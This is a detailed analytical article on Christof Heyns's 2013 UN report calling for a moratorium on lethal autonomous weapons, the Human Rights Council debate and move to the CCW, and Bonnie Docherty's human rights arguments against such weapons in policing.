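# Bonnie Docherty, the UN Human Rights Council and Christof Heyns's 2013 report on autonomous weapons

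## Heyns's April 2013 report: origins, argument and recommendations

In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African professor of human rights law and the UN's Special Rapporteur on unlawful killing, published the *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. It discussed weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Heyns called them "lethal autonomous robotics", but diplomats and lawyers now mostly call them autonomous weapons systems. He asked all states to halt the testing, production and use of these weapons until they had agreed on a framework for them.

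A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert who reports on one subject to the Human Rights Council, the UN body in which member states debate human rights. The Council can make recommendations and appoint experts, but it cannot make binding law. States negotiate weapons treaties elsewhere, including under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms, such as incendiary weapons. Its member states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal.

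The debate involves two bodies of law. International humanitarian law, or the laws of war, applies only in armed conflict. It permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters, but they must distinguish fighters from civilians (the rule of distinction) and must not attack where the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain (the rule of proportionality). International human rights law protects individuals against the state in both peace and war. Outside armed conflict, it allows the police to kill only as a last resort, against an imminent threat to life. A killing that violates the right to life is called an "arbitrary deprivation of life", and a killing that would be lawful in armed conflict may well be arbitrary outside it.

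Heyns taught at the University of Pretoria and took up his UN post in 2010. His other reports covered the death penalty, police use of force at demonstrations and the safety of journalists. Bonnie Docherty, a lawyer at Human Rights Watch and at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, had called for an outright ban on autonomous weapons five months before Heyns's report appeared. He drew on her work, and she later drew on his.

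### Two forerunners

Heyns's predecessor, Philip Alston, had already taken up the subject in his *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2010). He complained that human rights bodies treated robotics as an exotic topic that could wait until the machines were in use. At the time, no armed robot had carried out an attack that was more than semi-automated. But South Korea was testing a sentry gun on its northern border that, according to press accounts, could fire on its own, although human commanders still decided whether to fire.

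Alston asked who would answer for an unlawful killing by a robot: the programmer, the officials who approved the program, the commander, or a soldier who could have supervised the machine and chose not to. He also doubted that supervision would work as well as its advocates hoped, citing research in which operators' performance fell by half on average when they controlled just two unmanned aircraft at once. He wanted the UN Secretary-General to convene a group of soldiers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to consider safety standards at least as high as those for a comparable manned system, testing before deployment, and recorders that would let investigators reconstruct a killing. The group could also consider whether full automation of lethal force should ever be allowed.

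Heyns, who was new to the post, presented Alston's findings to the General Assembly's human rights committee, as The Express Tribune reported at the time. So the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* gives Heyns too much credit by calling him the first UN official to raise the alarm. Heyns described his report as repeating and strengthening Alston's proposal. He added the call for a moratorium and a much fuller argument for it.

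The second forerunner, from outside the UN, was "Losing Humanity", a 50-page report that Human Rights Watch (2012) released on 19 November 2012 with Docherty as its lead author. Harvard Law School's *IHRC report outlines concerns about killer robots* describes it as the first major publication on these weapons by a nongovernmental organization. Docherty and her colleagues sought a treaty that would absolutely prohibit the weapons' development, production and use. Although a human rights organization published it, the report was mainly about the laws of war, and its stated primary concern was the protection of civilians during armed conflict. Two days after its release, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomy in weapons. Amoroso, an international lawyer at the University of Cagliari, credits the two documents together with giving the debate its momentum.

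Heyns was by then preparing his own report. He consulted roboticists, soldiers, philosophers and lawyers in Pretoria in 2012, then held expert meetings in New York that October and in Florence the following February. Members of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinates, also gave him input several times, according to Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013). The campaign launched in London in April 2013, days before the UN put the report online. Heyns clearly listened to campaigners, but he said in the University of Pretoria's *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems on the agenda* (2014) that he had learned most from the military people.

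### In, on and out of the loop

Heyns used a definition that the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch already shared. It covers robotic weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets with no further input from an operator. He placed such systems at one end of a scale of human control. An armed drone has a human "in the loop" who decides when to use lethal force. A human "on the loop" watches, and can override, a machine that selects targets and fires by itself. With a human "out of the loop", nobody intervenes between activation and attack, although people still set the machine's goals and switch it on.

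Heyns worried about systems in the middle of this scale, which a human supervisor can override. A machine may decide in nanoseconds, using information the supervisor cannot practically see, and the power to override it is then of little use. Heyns counted such systems as fully autonomous in effect. His point about supervision is sensible, but it makes the scope of his proposed moratorium uncertain. He lists the US Navy's Phalanx gun, which automatically detects and engages incoming missiles, among the systems already in use with some degree of autonomy, but he never settles whether the moratorium would cover such defences.

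Heyns also distinguished "autonomous" from "automatic". Automatic machines, such as household appliances, work in structured and predictable settings, while autonomous ones work in open settings. Their actions there may be unpredictable, especially when they interact with other autonomous machines. Autonomy in this sense does not imply that a machine has free will or moral agency.

### Would war become too easy?

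Before turning to conduct in war, Heyns considered the decision to start one. He argued that people are averse to being killed, losing loved ones and killing others, and that these aversions restrain governments. This restraint is weaker when a state can send machines instead of soldiers. Its public may lose interest, and the use of force may become a mainly financial or diplomatic question.

Heyns reported an objection to this argument from Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors who oppose a ban. They argued that smart bombs and high-altitude air strikes also remove a political restraint by sparing the attacker's soldiers, so the same reasoning would count against every weapon that makes war less bloody for its user. Heyns replied that lowering a risk differs from abolishing it, and he doubted that "war" was still the right word for one-sided killing in which the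 attacker faces no danger at all. He added that total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people, because there might be more conflicts.

Heyns's first reply is weaker, because a drone pilot on another continent also faces almost no danger, and Heyns concedes that autonomous weapons take the problems of drones to their extreme. His point about total deaths is stronger, but it rests on a forecast for which he gives no figures.

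### Distinction and proportionality

Heyns wrote that the weapons should be prohibited if they could not comply with the laws of war. People disagree about what compliance means. Proponents compared the machine with the soldier who would otherwise decide, and soldiers do not always comply well. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", a software component intended to keep a robot's use of force within the law. Heyns carefully set out the proponents' argument that robots do not rape or act from revenge, panic or prejudice. A frightened soldier may shoot a stranger to save himself, whereas a robot can move closer and fire only after someone has fired on it. Some writers went further and suggested that commanders might have a duty to use the machines if they proved better at complying.

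Hollis (2017) summarizes Anderson and Waxman's policy conclusion as opposition to a ban and support for applying the existing laws of war. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) still uses the comparative standard, under which the use of an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation is permissible only if the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as humans.

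Heyns doubted that machines would often meet the legal requirements of distinction and proportionality. A robot would struggle to tell whether a soldier is wounded or surrendering. In a counter-insurgency, fighters wear no uniform and can be identified only by their conduct, which requires some understanding of their intentions. Proportionality seemed harder still, because a target's value changes from moment to moment and lawyers explain the rule through notions such as good faith, common sense and the "reasonable military commander", which nobody had yet turned into code.

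Even so, Heyns did not rule out that machines could comply. A system set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might meet the standard, but one that had to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not. He asked whether states could permit the use of such systems in some situations and prohibit it in others. He also noted a suggestion that commanders should at first make the proportionality judgement themselves and leave other tasks to the machine.

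This brought him close to the sharpest critic of "Losing Humanity". In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Michael Schmitt, who taught at the US Naval War College, accused Human Rights Watch of confusing an unlawful weapon with the unlawful use of a lawful one. Schmitt's example was a rifle, which is a lawful weapon even though someone may shoot a civilian with it. Biological weapons are unlawful whatever the target. Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles were lawful against troops in open desert and unlawful when fired towards cities. A machine that could not recognize civilians at all could therefore lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, where there would be no civilians to endanger. An anti-personnel system designed for cities, however, would itself be unlawful unless it could tell civilians from combatants.

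Schmitt also thought his opponents held machines to a higher standard than people. In 1988 the computers aboard the USS Vincennes correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack and shot it down. He argued that banning weapons still at the design stage would forfeit uses that might spare civilians.

Schmitt's distinction refutes the categorical claim that fully autonomous weapons could not obey the law, and Heyns in effect accepted it in his own pair of cases. But as Schmitt acknowledged, a machine that cannot recognize civilians, as in the desert example, must have limits on where or for how long it operates. Its lawfulness therefore depends on people predicting correctly who will be there. The two men differed mainly over what to do under uncertainty. Schmitt wanted case-by-case judgement under existing rules, without a ban in advance. Heyns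 put the burden on those who wished to deploy the weapons, and asked for "considerable proof" that a specific use should be permitted.

### Who answers for the dead

A robot has no moral agency, so nobody can punish it in any meaningful sense. Heyns considered who could be held responsible instead, from programmers and manufacturers to commanders and political leaders, and found difficulties with each. A commander may not understand the programming well enough to deserve criminal liability. Many people contribute to a single machine, and perhaps none of them understands how all its parts interact. Victims would have to bring civil suits from a foreign country, often without money. If nobody suitable could be found, there would be an accountability gap, and Heyns held that a weapon that makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible is unlawful for that reason alone.

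Heyns did not claim to have shown that the accountability gap was unavoidable, and he proposed several ways to close it. States could assign responsibility in advance as a condition of using the weapons. They could also install recording devices and review the footage after every lethal attack, regardless of who had died. Other options were to split responsibility among those involved or amend the rules on command responsibility. He also favoured more emphasis on the responsibility of the state itself. These proposals weaken accountability as a ground for a permanent ban, because a government could adopt several of them immediately. However, a person who accepts blame in advance for something unpredictable is perhaps more like an insurer than a culprit, and Heyns did not pursue that difficulty.

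### Outside armed conflict

Heyns gave twelve paragraphs to the laws of war and only four to states' use of the weapons outside armed conflict, where human rights law, his own field, governs. He expected the technology to spread beyond armed conflict, as drones had. States might hunt suspected terrorists in countries where no war exists, treating the whole world as one battlefield. At home they might use the machines to suppress demonstrations, fight "wars" on drugs or terrorize the population. Because human rights law sets stricter limits on killing than the laws of war, he saw a particular risk of arbitrary deprivation of life. He did not work through those limits one by one, as Docherty would a year later.

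He repeated an observation from the literature that robots neither question their commanders nor stage coups. "Losing Humanity" similarly warned that dictators' troops could no longer turn on them. Schmitt answered that emotion has also led to atrocities, including in Rwanda and the Balkans. That is a fair reply to anyone who relies on soldiers' compassion, but it does little to address the worry about obedience. Soldiers sometimes prevent massacres when enough of them refuse to take part, and a machine built to carry out its program removes that obstacle.

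### The overriding consideration

The arguments so far depend on how well the machines perform or how cleverly lawyers adapt the rules. Heyns then asked whether it would still be wrong to let autonomous weapons decide whom to kill, whether enemy soldiers or civilians, even if they could obey the laws of war and would save lives on average. He called this an "overriding consideration", meaning that if it is wrong, no level of technical competence can justify deployment.

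Heyns took a legal version of this idea from the philosopher Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), Asaro argues that the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity each implicitly require human judgement. He adds that under human rights law a state may override a person's right to life only under limited conditions. From these premises he derives a duty not to give a machine the power to initiate lethal force unless a human has determined, in every case, that the killing is morally and legally legitimate. In Heyns's summary, killing decided by a machine is inherently arbitrary and every resulting death is an arbitrary deprivation of life, an objection that better sensors would not remove.

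Heyns cited in support a 1907 Hague convention under which combatants must be "commanded by a person", and the Martens Clause, an old provision that appeals to humanity and the public conscience. But their drafters did not have autonomous weapons in mind. They assumed that a human would make the decisions, and it takes a further argument to show that the rules require one. The treaties do not contain an argument that would persuade someone who thinks the law exists to prevent wrongful deaths and who judges weapons by comparing their results.

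Heyns also had moral objections. He thought someone should have to bear the burden of each life taken. Machines "lack morality and mortality", he wrote, and using them to kill treats people as vermin. In reply to Arkin's comparison with human soldiers, he argued that soldiers are capable of depravity, but some show mercy that no rule demands. Machines calibrated to meet the legal minimum would never do more than it requires. This is his best reply, because something would be lost even if machines outperformed the average soldier. The size of that loss depends on how often soldiers show such mercy, and he had no evidence about that.

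Heyns never said that the overriding question had been answered. In his conclusions he reported "widespread concern" that killing by robots may denigrate the value of life. He also conceded that the weapons might comply with the law in certain circumstances, especially if used alongside human soldiers. If he had fully accepted Asaro's argument, it would have led him to a permanent ban.

### The debt to Docherty

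Heyns cited Docherty's work in six of his report's 92 footnotes. Five cite "Losing Humanity" on the call for a ban (alongside Schmitt's reply), the shared definition, the difficulty of reading intentions in a counter-insurgency, the complexity of the proportionality rule, and the link between accountability and deterrence. The sixth cites her 2007 article on cluster munitions as an overview of the activities that disarmament treaties restrict. All six concern the laws of war, accountability or disarmament. Heyns did not cite her in his passages on policing or on the wrongness of machine killing, where he relied on Asaro and other writers.

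### A pause instead of a ban

The treaty practice that Docherty had surveyed also shaped the form of Heyns's main recommendation. He wanted the Human Rights Council to ask every state to declare and implement its own moratorium on at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of autonomous weapons. The moratoria would last until states had established an internationally agreed framework. The list omits research and development, although he had named it among the activities that weapons treaties typically restrict. Elsewhere in the report he explained that the value of free scientific study discourages regulation at that stage, and that the same robotic platforms serve civilian and military purposes. The press statement of 30 May 2013, which Benjamin Wittes reprinted in *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots* (2013),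 was looser. It referred to a pause in "development and deployment" and did not mention testing.

The second recommendation revived Alston's proposal for an expert group, but with a different convener. The Council would invite the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to set up a High Level Panel, with members from law, robotics, computer science, military operations, diplomacy, conflict management, ethics and philosophy. Within a year, the panel would publish a report that took stock of the technology, assessed whether existing law was adequate and proposed a framework.

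Heyns also asked states to be as open as possible about their internal weapons reviews, including the metrics they use to test robotic systems, and to disclose at least the review process if not the outcome. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, but they conduct these reviews themselves and need not disclose the results.

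Heyns wanted a pause because nobody knows enough about a technology's risks to regulate it well before it exists, and vested interests may prevent control once it does. A moratorium would keep the choice open while experts studied the issue. Unlike with a ban, a state could join without first deciding whether machine killing is wrong in itself or whether engineers would one day succeed. Heyns told the University of Pretoria that the real question was how big a role technology should play in targeting decisions, not whether it should play one.

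The same thinking explains his praise for the Pentagon. Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also bars the development and fielding of fully autonomous lethal systems unless officials follow certain approval procedures. Heyns called this "a form of moratorium" and hoped it would help win support for national moratoria elsewhere. The description is generous, because the moratorium he wanted would end only with an international agreement, whereas senior American officials could approve a weapon under the directive whenever they judged it ready. But the directive gave Heyns a precedent to cite before the Council, since the United States, a major potential producer of the weapons, had already accepted in writing that they needed special control.

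## The Council debate of 30 May 2013 and the move to the CCW

Heyns presented his report to the Human Rights Council in Geneva on 30 May 2013, and the discussion that followed was the first on autonomous weapons in any multilateral forum. It was an "interactive dialogue", in which an expert presents a report, states and NGOs comment for up to three minutes each, and the expert replies, with no vote. The speakers had much else to cover, according to a summary by UN Geneva, the UN's office there. The Council had paired Heyns with its expert on internally displaced people, and he was also reporting on killings in India, Turkey, Albania and Ecuador. India criticized his findings on India and did not mention autonomous weapons.

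Sources disagree about how many countries discussed the weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Consensus* (2013) lists 20. *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), by Article 36, a British member of the campaign, gives 24. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, gave 26 in a Human Rights Watch article that week. Her fuller report, issued in July, prints verbatim statements by 19 states and three groups of states. The 24 seems to come from a list in that report which counts Pakistan twice and includes the European Union, and also Iraq and Uganda, which spoke about other matters. Even 19 is slightly high, because it includes Sweden, which only promised a resolution for the following year and asked about Heyns's next report, on drones.

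### The campaign in Geneva

Campaigners had been lobbying for weeks. On 19 April, a week before the UN put the report online, Human Rights Watch briefed diplomats from 13 countries. Campaigners in at least 14 countries then wrote asking their governments to endorse Heyns's recommendations. In a letter to the American ambassador to the Council, Human Rights Watch (2013) argued that Heyns was in effect urging other states to take steps similar to those the United States was already taking.

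On 28 May Steve Goose, who ran Human Rights Watch's arms division, and Peter Asaro, whose legal argument Heyns had borrowed, briefed about 20 journalists. They then spoke to about 60 people, many of them diplomats, at an event chaired by Beatrice Fihn of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. On 30 May Fihn addressed the Council on behalf of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013). She welcomed the moratorium as a first step towards a comprehensive ban and said that nobody could call existing law adequate before a public debate had taken place. The International Association of Democratic Lawyers told the Council that national moratoria were not enough and that states should ban the weapons outright.

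Docherty has no recorded role in Geneva that week. The flyer for the event, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Civil society views on the new UN report on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013), lists only Goose, Asaro and Fihn, and Wareham's detailed account of the lobbying does not mention her. The Human Rights Watch (2013) press release of 28 May quotes Goose and cites "Losing Humanity" without naming Docherty, its lead author. A captioned Human Rights Watch photograph shows her at the campaign's launch in April. She seems to have contributed to the debate itself only through the 2012 report and Heyns's footnotes.

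### A pause, a ban or neither

Only Sierra Leone and Cuba clearly backed national moratoria. Sierra Leone repeated Heyns's recommendation almost word for word. Cuba backed it although its written text had not mentioned a moratorium. Algeria referred to the moratorium and asked what further measures might regulate the weapons. Iran said that Heyns's recommendations needed careful consideration.

Pakistan wanted to go further and ban the use of the weapons. It argued that experience with drones had shown how hard it is to restrict a technology once states have it, and that developing countries would suffer most because they had borne the brunt of wars since the Cold War. It cited the CCW protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent. This is an imperfect precedent because the protocol covers lasers whose specific purpose is to blind, whereas Heyns had noted that autonomous weapons combine many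 multipurpose technologies and may be harder to restrict. Pakistan was more cautious when it spoke for the 56 states of the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, asking Heyns whether national moratoria would be sufficient or whether states should start a process towards a ban.

The United Kingdom was the only state to oppose a ban openly. It considered existing international law "sufficient to regulate the use of such systems". The campaign's website and Article 36 both reported that it had also rejected a moratorium, but the British statement does not mention one. On 17 June Alistair Burt, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that the weapons "will not" be able to meet the requirements of international law, according to *Parliamentary debate*, published by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the UN. Article 36 reported that he also said the UK had no such weapons and did not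 intend to develop them. If Burt was right, existing law already forbids their use, and a treaty would only make that prohibition explicit. A government that believed this had little to lose from a ban, unless it expected the technology or its own opinion to change.

France said that it did not have or intend to acquire robotic weapons able to fire independently, and that humans must keep their role in the decision to open fire. It did not endorse a moratorium.

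The United States thanked Heyns for recognizing its directive, which he had praised as a form of moratorium, but described it as a "prudent, flexible, and responsible framework" for developing and using autonomous capabilities. It added that some existing weapons met his definition, such as the ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot missile defences, which it had operated for decades. This exposed the uncertainty about scope in his report, since a moratorium on use, taken literally, would have required the United States to switch off the autonomous mode of these systems.

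Germany thought three recommendations worth considering: compliance with international law, openness about new weapons, and international debate. The campaign had asked governments to endorse four, including the moratorium, which Germany left out. Germany also suggested that states report unmanned systems to the UN Register of Conventional Arms.

Most of the remaining speakers raised concerns without committing themselves. China and Egypt wanted further study. Morocco suggested a code of conduct that would balance legitimate military needs against the right to life, and Mexico wanted limits on highly lethal arms. Indonesia asked how democratic control of armed forces might help, and Austria asked about ethical guidelines. Russia warned that autonomous weapons could undermine the international legal order, while the Latin American and Caribbean states feared an arms race. Brazil shared many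 of Heyns's worries, including that war would become trivial and that armed groups would acquire the weapons, but it took no position on the moratorium.

Some of the criticism was really about drones. Iran faulted Heyns for not condemning the American use of "lethal autonomous robotics" in Pakistan and Afghanistan, though the United States told the same meeting that human operators controlled the weapons on its unmanned aircraft at all times. Cuba also spoke of drones and autonomous robots together, so its support for a moratorium does not clearly show that it opposed autonomy itself. The UK asked the Council to keep the two subjects separate.

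Wareham wrote afterwards that no state had defended the status quo, though the British statement came close. She was right that nobody opposed further discussion. States had yet to settle who should hold it and where.

### Who should study the weapons, and where

Brazil, Switzerland and Sierra Leone supported the panel of experts that Heyns wanted the High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene. Germany took note of the idea and advised great care in drafting the panel's mandate. Austria found the proposal interesting but thought the Council was the wrong framework for it, and France questioned whether a panel under the High Commissioner was needed. Heyns may have expected these objections. In his press statement that day, which Wittes reprinted, he allowed for the High Commissioner to work with other UN bodies to convene the panel, an option the report's recommendation did not include.

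The European Union said that the issue did not sit "squarely within the work of this council" and belonged in arms control forums. The UK agreed that the Council should not deal with it. The United States said that the issue went beyond the Council's core expertise, and asked for a forum focused on the laws of war that included military and technical experts and the states adopting or considering the technology. None of the three named a specific forum, but France called the CCW the best place to assemble the necessary legal, technical and military skills. Brazil also suggested the CCW, but "without prejudice" to the Council's need to examine the issue for itself. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Human rights concerns over killer robots* (2014) said that France, Switzerland, the UK and the United States had all called for the CCW, but the verbatim statements confirm this only for France.

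Other speakers expected the Council to stay involved. Sierra Leone thought it timely to view the technology "under a human rights lens", and the Organization of Islamic Cooperation looked forward to more debate in the Council. Even a statement from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) listed human rights law among the fields involved and referred to UN "forums" in the plural.

The case for moving the issue to the CCW was roughly that the laws of war govern weapons and the Council has no military expertise. The legal claim is the weak point, because the laws of war govern weapons only in armed conflict. Heyns had opened his presentation with the case of a repressive government using the machines against its domestic opponents, where human rights law alone would apply. Sierra Leone asked whether using them to kill terrorism suspects outside conflict zones, without trial, would amount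 to extrajudicial execution. Russia asked about non-combat uses. Such questions fall clearly within the mandate of a Special Rapporteur on unlawful killing, and an arms control forum has no particular competence to answer them.

The European Union said it agreed with Heyns that the laws of war govern these weapons, though he had written that human rights law applies to them as well. Germany was more exact, treating the laws of war as the *lex specialis* (the more specific law that takes priority) in armed conflict and adding human rights law "where applicable".

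France made the subtler objection that a summary execution is wrong whatever the means, so the Council had no reason to single out one kind of weapon. This is true of most weapons, since police who murder a demonstrator violate the right to life whether they use a rifle or a drone. But Heyns had asked whether a killing is arbitrary because a machine chose the victim. If so, the means is part of what makes the killing wrong, and France assumed otherwise without defending the assumption. According to AFP's *UN human rights expert demands freeze on robot weapons* (2013), Heyns told the Council that human rights require people to "retain meaningful control over weapons of war", which is a claim about human rights law even though it concerns military weapons.

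The point about expertise was stronger. Diplomats who work on human rights are not well placed to judge missile defences, although Heyns's panel would have included specialists in robotics and military operations. His report also dealt mainly with the laws of war, which made the objection easier to raise. Anyone who wanted a binding ban had a further reason to prefer the CCW, because the Council could not make one and CCW states had already banned blinding lasers.

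All this was a good reason for the CCW to take up the subject, but not for the Council to drop it. Brazil took the soundest position in the debate, and Heyns expressed much the same view in his closing remarks, saying that both the disarmament and human rights communities should deal with the issue.

### The mandate of 15 November 2013

France was due to chair the CCW's annual meeting that November, so it could act on its own suggestion. The subject came up first in October in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief, recalled in the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that she had repeatedly urged states to move the discussion there from the Assembly's human rights committee, and that 16 countries had spoken in favour of using the CCW. Her account starts from Heyns's report on drones rather than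 the one he presented in May, so its sequence of events is not fully reliable. She also noted that the CCW decides by consensus while the General Assembly decides by majority, a difference she thought was "clearly important to Member States". States that did not want a treaty therefore had a reason besides expertise to prefer the CCW.

On 11 November Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, the French ambassador, proposed a three-day informal meeting of experts. Mia Gandenberger described the bargaining in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013), written for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme that Fihn managed. India secured a phrase tying the discussion to the convention's objectives and purposes. Cuba wanted to delete "emerging technologies", but Israel and the United States refused. China then proposed adding "existing" technologies, also without success. Because the text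 mentioned only "emerging" technologies, states could later argue that systems such as Aegis and Patriot lay outside the discussion.

On 15 November the CCW's 117 member states agreed by consensus to hold the meeting from 13 to 16 May 2014, a day longer than France had proposed. It would discuss "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Simon-Michel would chair it and report to the next annual meeting "under his own responsibility". *Meeting Set to Discuss Autonomous Arms* (Arms Control Today, 2013) explained that this meant the participants did not have to approve his report. He told the magazine it was too early to say where the process would lead.

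A timeline published by UNODA presents this decision as following from Heyns's report. The report helped put the subject on the agenda, but CCW states adopted neither of its main proposals. They did not call for a moratorium, and they scheduled four days of informal talks instead of creating an independent panel with a year to propose a framework. The mandate for the talks did not set a goal of negotiating a treaty or mention human control or human rights.

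Human Rights Watch (2013) nevertheless called the decision "a major leap forward", hoped for a new CCW protocol banning the weapons, and considered the mandate broad enough to cover legal, ethical and societal questions. The wording excluded very little, but the CCW exists to restrict weapons that cause soldiers needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately, and police use of armed robots does not fit easily within those purposes.

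Sarah Knuckey, a lawyer who had advised Alston on his 2010 report, welcomed the decision in Just Security's *Major New Step Forward For International Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2013). But she warned that states had given up on the CCW over landmines and cluster munitions, largely because it was slow and could not reach consensus, and had negotiated treaties on those weapons elsewhere. In those debates, too, some had argued that existing law was sufficient.

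Austria and Brazil told the November meeting that its decision should not prevent other UN bodies, such as the Human Rights Council, from acting within their own mandates. Article 36 and Human Rights Watch also stressed that the subject was relevant to the Council. The agreed mandate does not include such a reservation.

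## Docherty's human rights case, 2014 to 2025

The CCW's mandate did not mention human rights, but Docherty researched and wrote a 26-page study of what autonomous weapons would mean for human rights law. Human Rights Watch published the study, *Shaking the Foundations*, on 12 May 2014, the day before the experts met in Geneva. Human Rights Watch (2014) called it the first report to assess in detail the risks the weapons would pose in law enforcement.

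"Losing Humanity" had been about civilians in war, as had most of the debate since. Like Heyns, Docherty expected the weapons to spread to policing and to counterterrorism outside armed conflict. In an article that June, she pointed out that the CCW could not deal with such uses because it applies only to armed conflict. Human rights law has no such limit, and it is stricter about killing, so a machine that could lawfully be used in battle might still be unlawful for any police force to use.

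### Three tests for a police killing

The right to life appears in Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty: "No one shall be arbitrarily deprived of his life." The drafters understood "arbitrary" to cover unjust killings as well as unlawful ones, and chose not to list the killings that states could permit. Docherty turned to two UN standards for the details, a 1979 code of conduct for law enforcement officials and the 1990 Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms. Neither is a treaty, but both help lawyers interpret the Covenant. She drew three tests from them. Force must be necessary, a last resort and proportionate to the threat, and a killing that fails any one of these tests is arbitrary.

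Suppose a frightened man is standing in the doorway of his flat with a pistol, and the police send an armed machine that can fire without human approval. Under the Basic Principles, officials may intentionally kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". The machine's camera may detect the pistol as well as an officer would, but necessity depends on whether the man is about to use it. Docherty argued that the clues lie in the man's voice, face and posture, which an officer can read partly because the officer is also human. The man may also look more dangerous than he is if he does not know how to surrender to a robot.

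Even if a person is dangerous, the police must try any milder method that might work. Officers train in persuasion and negotiation, and they often calm people by appealing to their reason, emotions or interests. In 2014 Docherty thought it unlikely that a robot could "talk down" someone in a standoff, restrain them or take them prisoner.

If everything else fails, the police may use only as much force as the threat requires. An officer would consider the man's background, mental state and demands, and Docherty argued that no programmer could anticipate every combination of these. She added that people are restrained by a natural reluctance to kill, which machines lack. This is the weakest part of the argument. She conceded that human rights law does not require compassion, which only helps people to comply with it. Her evidence also came from soldiers rather than police. It included S. L.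 A. Marshall's claim that only 15 to 20 per cent of American troops in the Second World War would fire at the enemy, a figure that military historians have long disputed.

### The same man in a war

The right to life still applies in wartime, but lawyers use the laws of war to decide whether a killing was arbitrary. If the man in the doorway is an enemy fighter, a soldier may shoot him without waiting for an imminent threat or trying to talk to him first, unless he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. If he is a civilian taking no part in the fighting, the soldier may not target him. The soldier therefore mainly has to determine who the man is, whereas the police officer had to judge what he was about to do.

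In policing, proportionality limits the force used against the person targeted, but in war it protects only civilians, so a fighter's own death does not count as harm.

Docherty doubted, as Heyns had, that machines could follow the wartime rules, but her case is stronger for policing. Schmitt's example of an empty desert has no equivalent in policing, because the police use lethal force against particular people and all three tests protect the person targeted.

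### Better than a human officer?

Human officers fail these tests too, and a machine could do better without being perfect. Docherty accepts that soldiers and police often violate human rights egregiously. But in a statement that the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic published in 2025, she argued that "it would be worse to replace them with machines", because people are at least able to uphold rights and understand the consequences of their actions. That is true of people in general, though it does not help a bystander shot by a panicking officer. If machines killed fewer innocent people, the right to life would seem to favour using them, and Docherty would have to rely on accountability or dignity instead.

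Some of her claims about what machines cannot do are also out of date. In 2014 no machine could hold a real conversation with the man in the doorway, but language models now can. Yet Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Docherty's 61-page expansion of the earlier study, still says there is "little prospect" of a machine that could defuse a standoff as a human could. That prediction no longer looks safe. Researchers could test the separate question of whether a frightened man would trust the machine enough to put down his pistol.

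Docherty responded to uncertainty about the technology by borrowing the precautionary principle from a 1992 declaration on the environment. Under this principle, states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. She cited a 2013 letter in which more than 270 scientists and engineers doubted that the technology would develop far enough. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) added that defenders of the weapons could not prove that a technical solution would work, and that states are reluctant to give up a weapon once they have invested in it. These are good reasons to stop early, but they support Heyns's moratorium at least as well as a permanent ban, since research might settle the uncertainty.

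### Nobody to prosecute

The Covenant also gives people a right to an effective remedy when someone violates their rights. The Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that interprets the Covenant and is separate from the Human Rights Council, takes this to include a duty to investigate serious violations and bring the perpetrators to justice. States must also provide reparations, such as compensation. Suppose the machine shoots the man after he has put down his pistol, and nobody intended or foresaw this. Docherty considered the possible defendants and thought all of them would probably escape liability.

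The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it would deter nothing and give the man's family no satisfaction.

The officer who sent the machine might be liable under the doctrine of superior responsibility (command responsibility, in military terms). It applies to superiors who knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing or about to commit a crime, and who failed to prevent or punish it. But this officer may have been unable to predict the shot, and therefore to prevent it, and nobody can punish a robot afterwards. Human Rights Watch later added a more basic difficulty, which is that the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a machine lacks the mental state needed to commit one.

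A programmer who deliberately wrote code to kill people unlawfully would be guilty, but one who made an unforeseen error probably would not be, and a victim's family might have to bring a civil suit. Docherty thought that even holding the programmer responsible in this way could be unfair. She quoted the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who compared it to holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving home.

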